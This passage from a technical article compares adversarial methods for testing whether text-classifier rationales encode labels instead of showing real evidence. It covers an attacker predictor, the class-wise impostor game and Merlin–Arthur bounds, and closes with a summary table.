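The same calculation applies to punctuation, though. A full stop occurs in nearly every review of either kind, so the predictor would still assign the positive label a probability of 0.75 when given one. The extra training doesn't remove this code, but it raises the loss from zero to 0.42 bits. Words that the attacker can't find in the other class now give a lower loss, so training favours a generator that selects them instead. Where the only real evidence is weak, a code may still give the lower loss.

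On the beer reviews, Liu and colleagues measured how often the attacker could reverse the predictor's answer. They describe the success rate against Lei and colleagues' model, trained in the usual way, as "remarkably high". With the extra training, the rate stayed around 50%, the level of random classification. They conclude that the original predictor had learned meaningless patterns and that the extra training removed them.

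A high success rate can also come from real sentiment about the wrong aspect. A review that praises a beer's looks may complain about its taste, and if the attacker selects the complaint, the predictor gives the wrong label. Liu and colleagues welcome the correction in this case, since the predictor should ignore taste when the label is about appearance. But the success rate combines these cases with those caused by codes, so it doesn't show how common each is.

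Agreement with human highlights improved in all nine beer settings, by 0.9 to 9.0 points of F1. With about 10% of the words selected, F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8 for appearance, from 63.7 to 66.6 for aroma and from 58.7 to 62.0 for palate. The largest gain was on hotel service, from 33.5 to 47.1. All the text experiments used a single random seed, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance, although chance alone would probably not produce a gain every time.

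For comparison, Liu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to select rationales. After fine-tuning on the labels, it reached an F1 of 60.2 for appearance, 59.8 for aroma and 50.4 for palate, which is slightly better than the attack-trained model on appearance and clearly worse on the other two. They did not control the length of its rationales or test them for encoding. The Llama 3 highlights show that good overlap with human highlights can't rule out encoding, because a person would probably have marked "hollow" too.

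### An impostor for each class

Chang and colleagues used a similar opposition in 2019, with a second generator in place of the attacker. Each label has two generators and a discriminator. To find evidence for "positive", the first generator selects words from positive reviews and the second selects words from negative reviews. The discriminator receives one of these selections and predicts which kind of review it came from. The first generator is rewarded when the prediction is correct, and the second when it is wrong.

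In this game, a code based on punctuation doesn't help the discriminator. If the honest generator selects a full stop from every positive review, the impostor does the same in the negative reviews, and the discriminator can only guess. The honest generator does better with words that the impostor rarely finds in negative reviews. Suppose "gorgeous" occurs in 20% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones. The impostor can then select the word in at most 2% of its reviews. If both kinds of review are equally common, a review from which "gorgeous" was selected is about 91% likely to be positive.

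Chang and colleagues prove that the best strategy for the honest generator is to select words more common in its own class. Their proof treats a text as an unordered collection of words. It also assumes that, once the label is known, words occur independently and the generators select each one independently. Under these assumptions, a generator can't use one word to decide whether to show another, which rules out the hidden switch. The claim that the method will not suffer from degeneration is therefore proven only for this simplified setting, and the paper doesn't measure codes in its trained models.

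The method can also show evidence both for and against a label. From a review labelled positive for appearance, it selected "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" as evidence for the label and "really light body like water" as evidence against it. The second phrase describes how the beer feels in the mouth, not how it looks, but a reader who saw it alone might well guess a negative label.

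With about 10% of the words selected, Chang and colleagues' model had a higher F1 against human highlights than the model of Lei and colleagues on appearance (59.9 vs. 56.2) and palate (50.9 vs. 47.5), but a much lower F1 on aroma (40.1 vs. 57.3). Chang and colleagues suggest that the human highlights for aroma often mix praise and criticism, while their generator is meant to select only one of the two. To fill its quota, the generator sometimes selected words expressing sentiment about other aspects.

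### Merlin, Morgana and a bound on information

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma et al., 2024) turns this kind of contest into a numerical guarantee. The names come from interactive proofs, a branch of complexity theory in which a verifier checks claims from an untrusted prover. Arthur is the classifier. Merlin selects features that lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana selects features that lead it to the wrong one. Arthur's input doesn't show which of them made the selection, and Arthur can output "Don't know!" instead of a class.

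Two success rates on test data summarise the game. Completeness is the share of inputs that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's features. Soundness is the share on which Morgana fails to make him name the wrong class. If Merlin uses a full stop as a code, Arthur has to either trust full stops or reject them. If he trusts them, Morgana can fool him and soundness is low. If he rejects them, Merlin fails and completeness is low.

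The rates matter because they limit how uninformative Merlin's features can be. Wäldchen and colleagues measure a feature by its precision: among all inputs that contain it, the share with the same class as the input it came from. This counts every input with those words, whether or not Merlin would have selected them there, so a code earns no credit. On average, the information that the features carry about the class is at least

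H(Y) − H_b(precision)

where H_b(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. For two equally common classes, an average precision of 0.95 guarantees at least 0.71 bits, and a precision of 0.5 guarantees nothing.

Their first theorem connects this to the game. Suppose Merlin's strategy is fixed and Arthur responds as well as he can to the strongest possible Morgana. If Merlin fails or Morgana succeeds on a share ε of the inputs, then one can discard at most a share ε of the data so that, among the remaining inputs, each feature Merlin selects occurs in only one class.

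The coin example shows that this can expose a hidden switch. Suppose the label always equals a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. If Merlin sends the right bit but not c, Morgana can send the other bit, which is wrong in half of all cases. Arthur can reject some bits, but then Merlin fails in other cases, so ε never falls below 0.5. If Merlin also sends c, Arthur can reject any bit that arrives with the wrong value of c, and ε is zero. The complement was uninformative in both cases.

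The guarantee has a gap because it applies to the reduced data. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with 14 pictures in two classes. In one class, six pictures each show a different fish and a seventh shows six fruits. In the other, six pictures each show one of those fruits and the seventh shows all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This strategy fails only on the two pictures with six objects, so ε is 1/7. But every fish occurs once in each class, so its precision is 0.5 and it carries no information about the class. Morgana could exploit any of the fish, but only in the one picture that shows all six.

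Wäldchen and colleagues call this asymmetric feature correlation. They measure it with a factor κ, which is 6 here. A second theorem includes κ in a bound for the full data and doesn't require the players to be optimal. κ is difficult to calculate for real data, but they prove that it can't exceed the number of possible features in one input. That limit is 91 if a rationale is ten consecutive words out of 100, but about 17 trillion if any ten words will do, which is too large to be useful in practice. A very long review that happens to contain many words typical of the other class would be the equivalent of the crowded picture.

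Unlike the class-wise game, the theory doesn't assume that features occur independently, and it lets Merlin and Morgana choose each feature based on the whole input. It covers only two classes, and every input must have one definite class. Wäldchen and colleagues tested their bounds on small datasets, including the handwritten digits, where they could check the information directly. They also give counterexamples showing that the three-player game of Yu and colleagues doesn't straightforwardly lead to similar bounds.

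Measured soundness depends on how good Morgana is. A weak Morgana rarely fools Arthur, which makes the features seem more informative than they are. Similarly, a weak complement predictor makes a bad rationale seem comprehensive.

### How the tests compare with the complement test

The costs below are for testing or training one generator on one dataset.

| Test | What it examines | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
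|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complement predictor | Label information in the unselected words | Codes that leave the evidence unselected | Hidden switches with no label information of their own; codes added to complete evidence. Also penalises repeated evidence | A new predictor for each generator |
| EVAL-X | The selected words, read by a judge trained on random masks | Codes in positions or uninformative words | Words chosen to suit a known label and, if one uses accuracy, hidden switches; selections that exploit the judge's errors | One judge, reusable for other generators |
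| STRIPE-X | Dependence between selection and label, given the words | In principle every kind of encoding, including hidden switches | Slight encoding, or dependence that the networks underestimate | A judge, plus a second network for each generator |
| Attacker | Whether other selections reverse the prediction | Codes that also work in texts of the other class | Codes that are hard to copy there. Also counts real but off-topic sentiment | A third network during training |
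| Class-wise game | Whether an impostor can imitate the selection | Punctuation and other words common to both classes | No guarantee when words depend on each other; gives no score for encoding | Two generators and a discriminator for each class, with shared weights |
| Merlin–Arthur | Arthur's errors with a helpful and a hostile selector | Codes and hidden switches that the hostile selector can exploit; also gives a lower bound on information | Uninformative features concentrated in a few texts of the other class | A strong hostile selector; two classes only |
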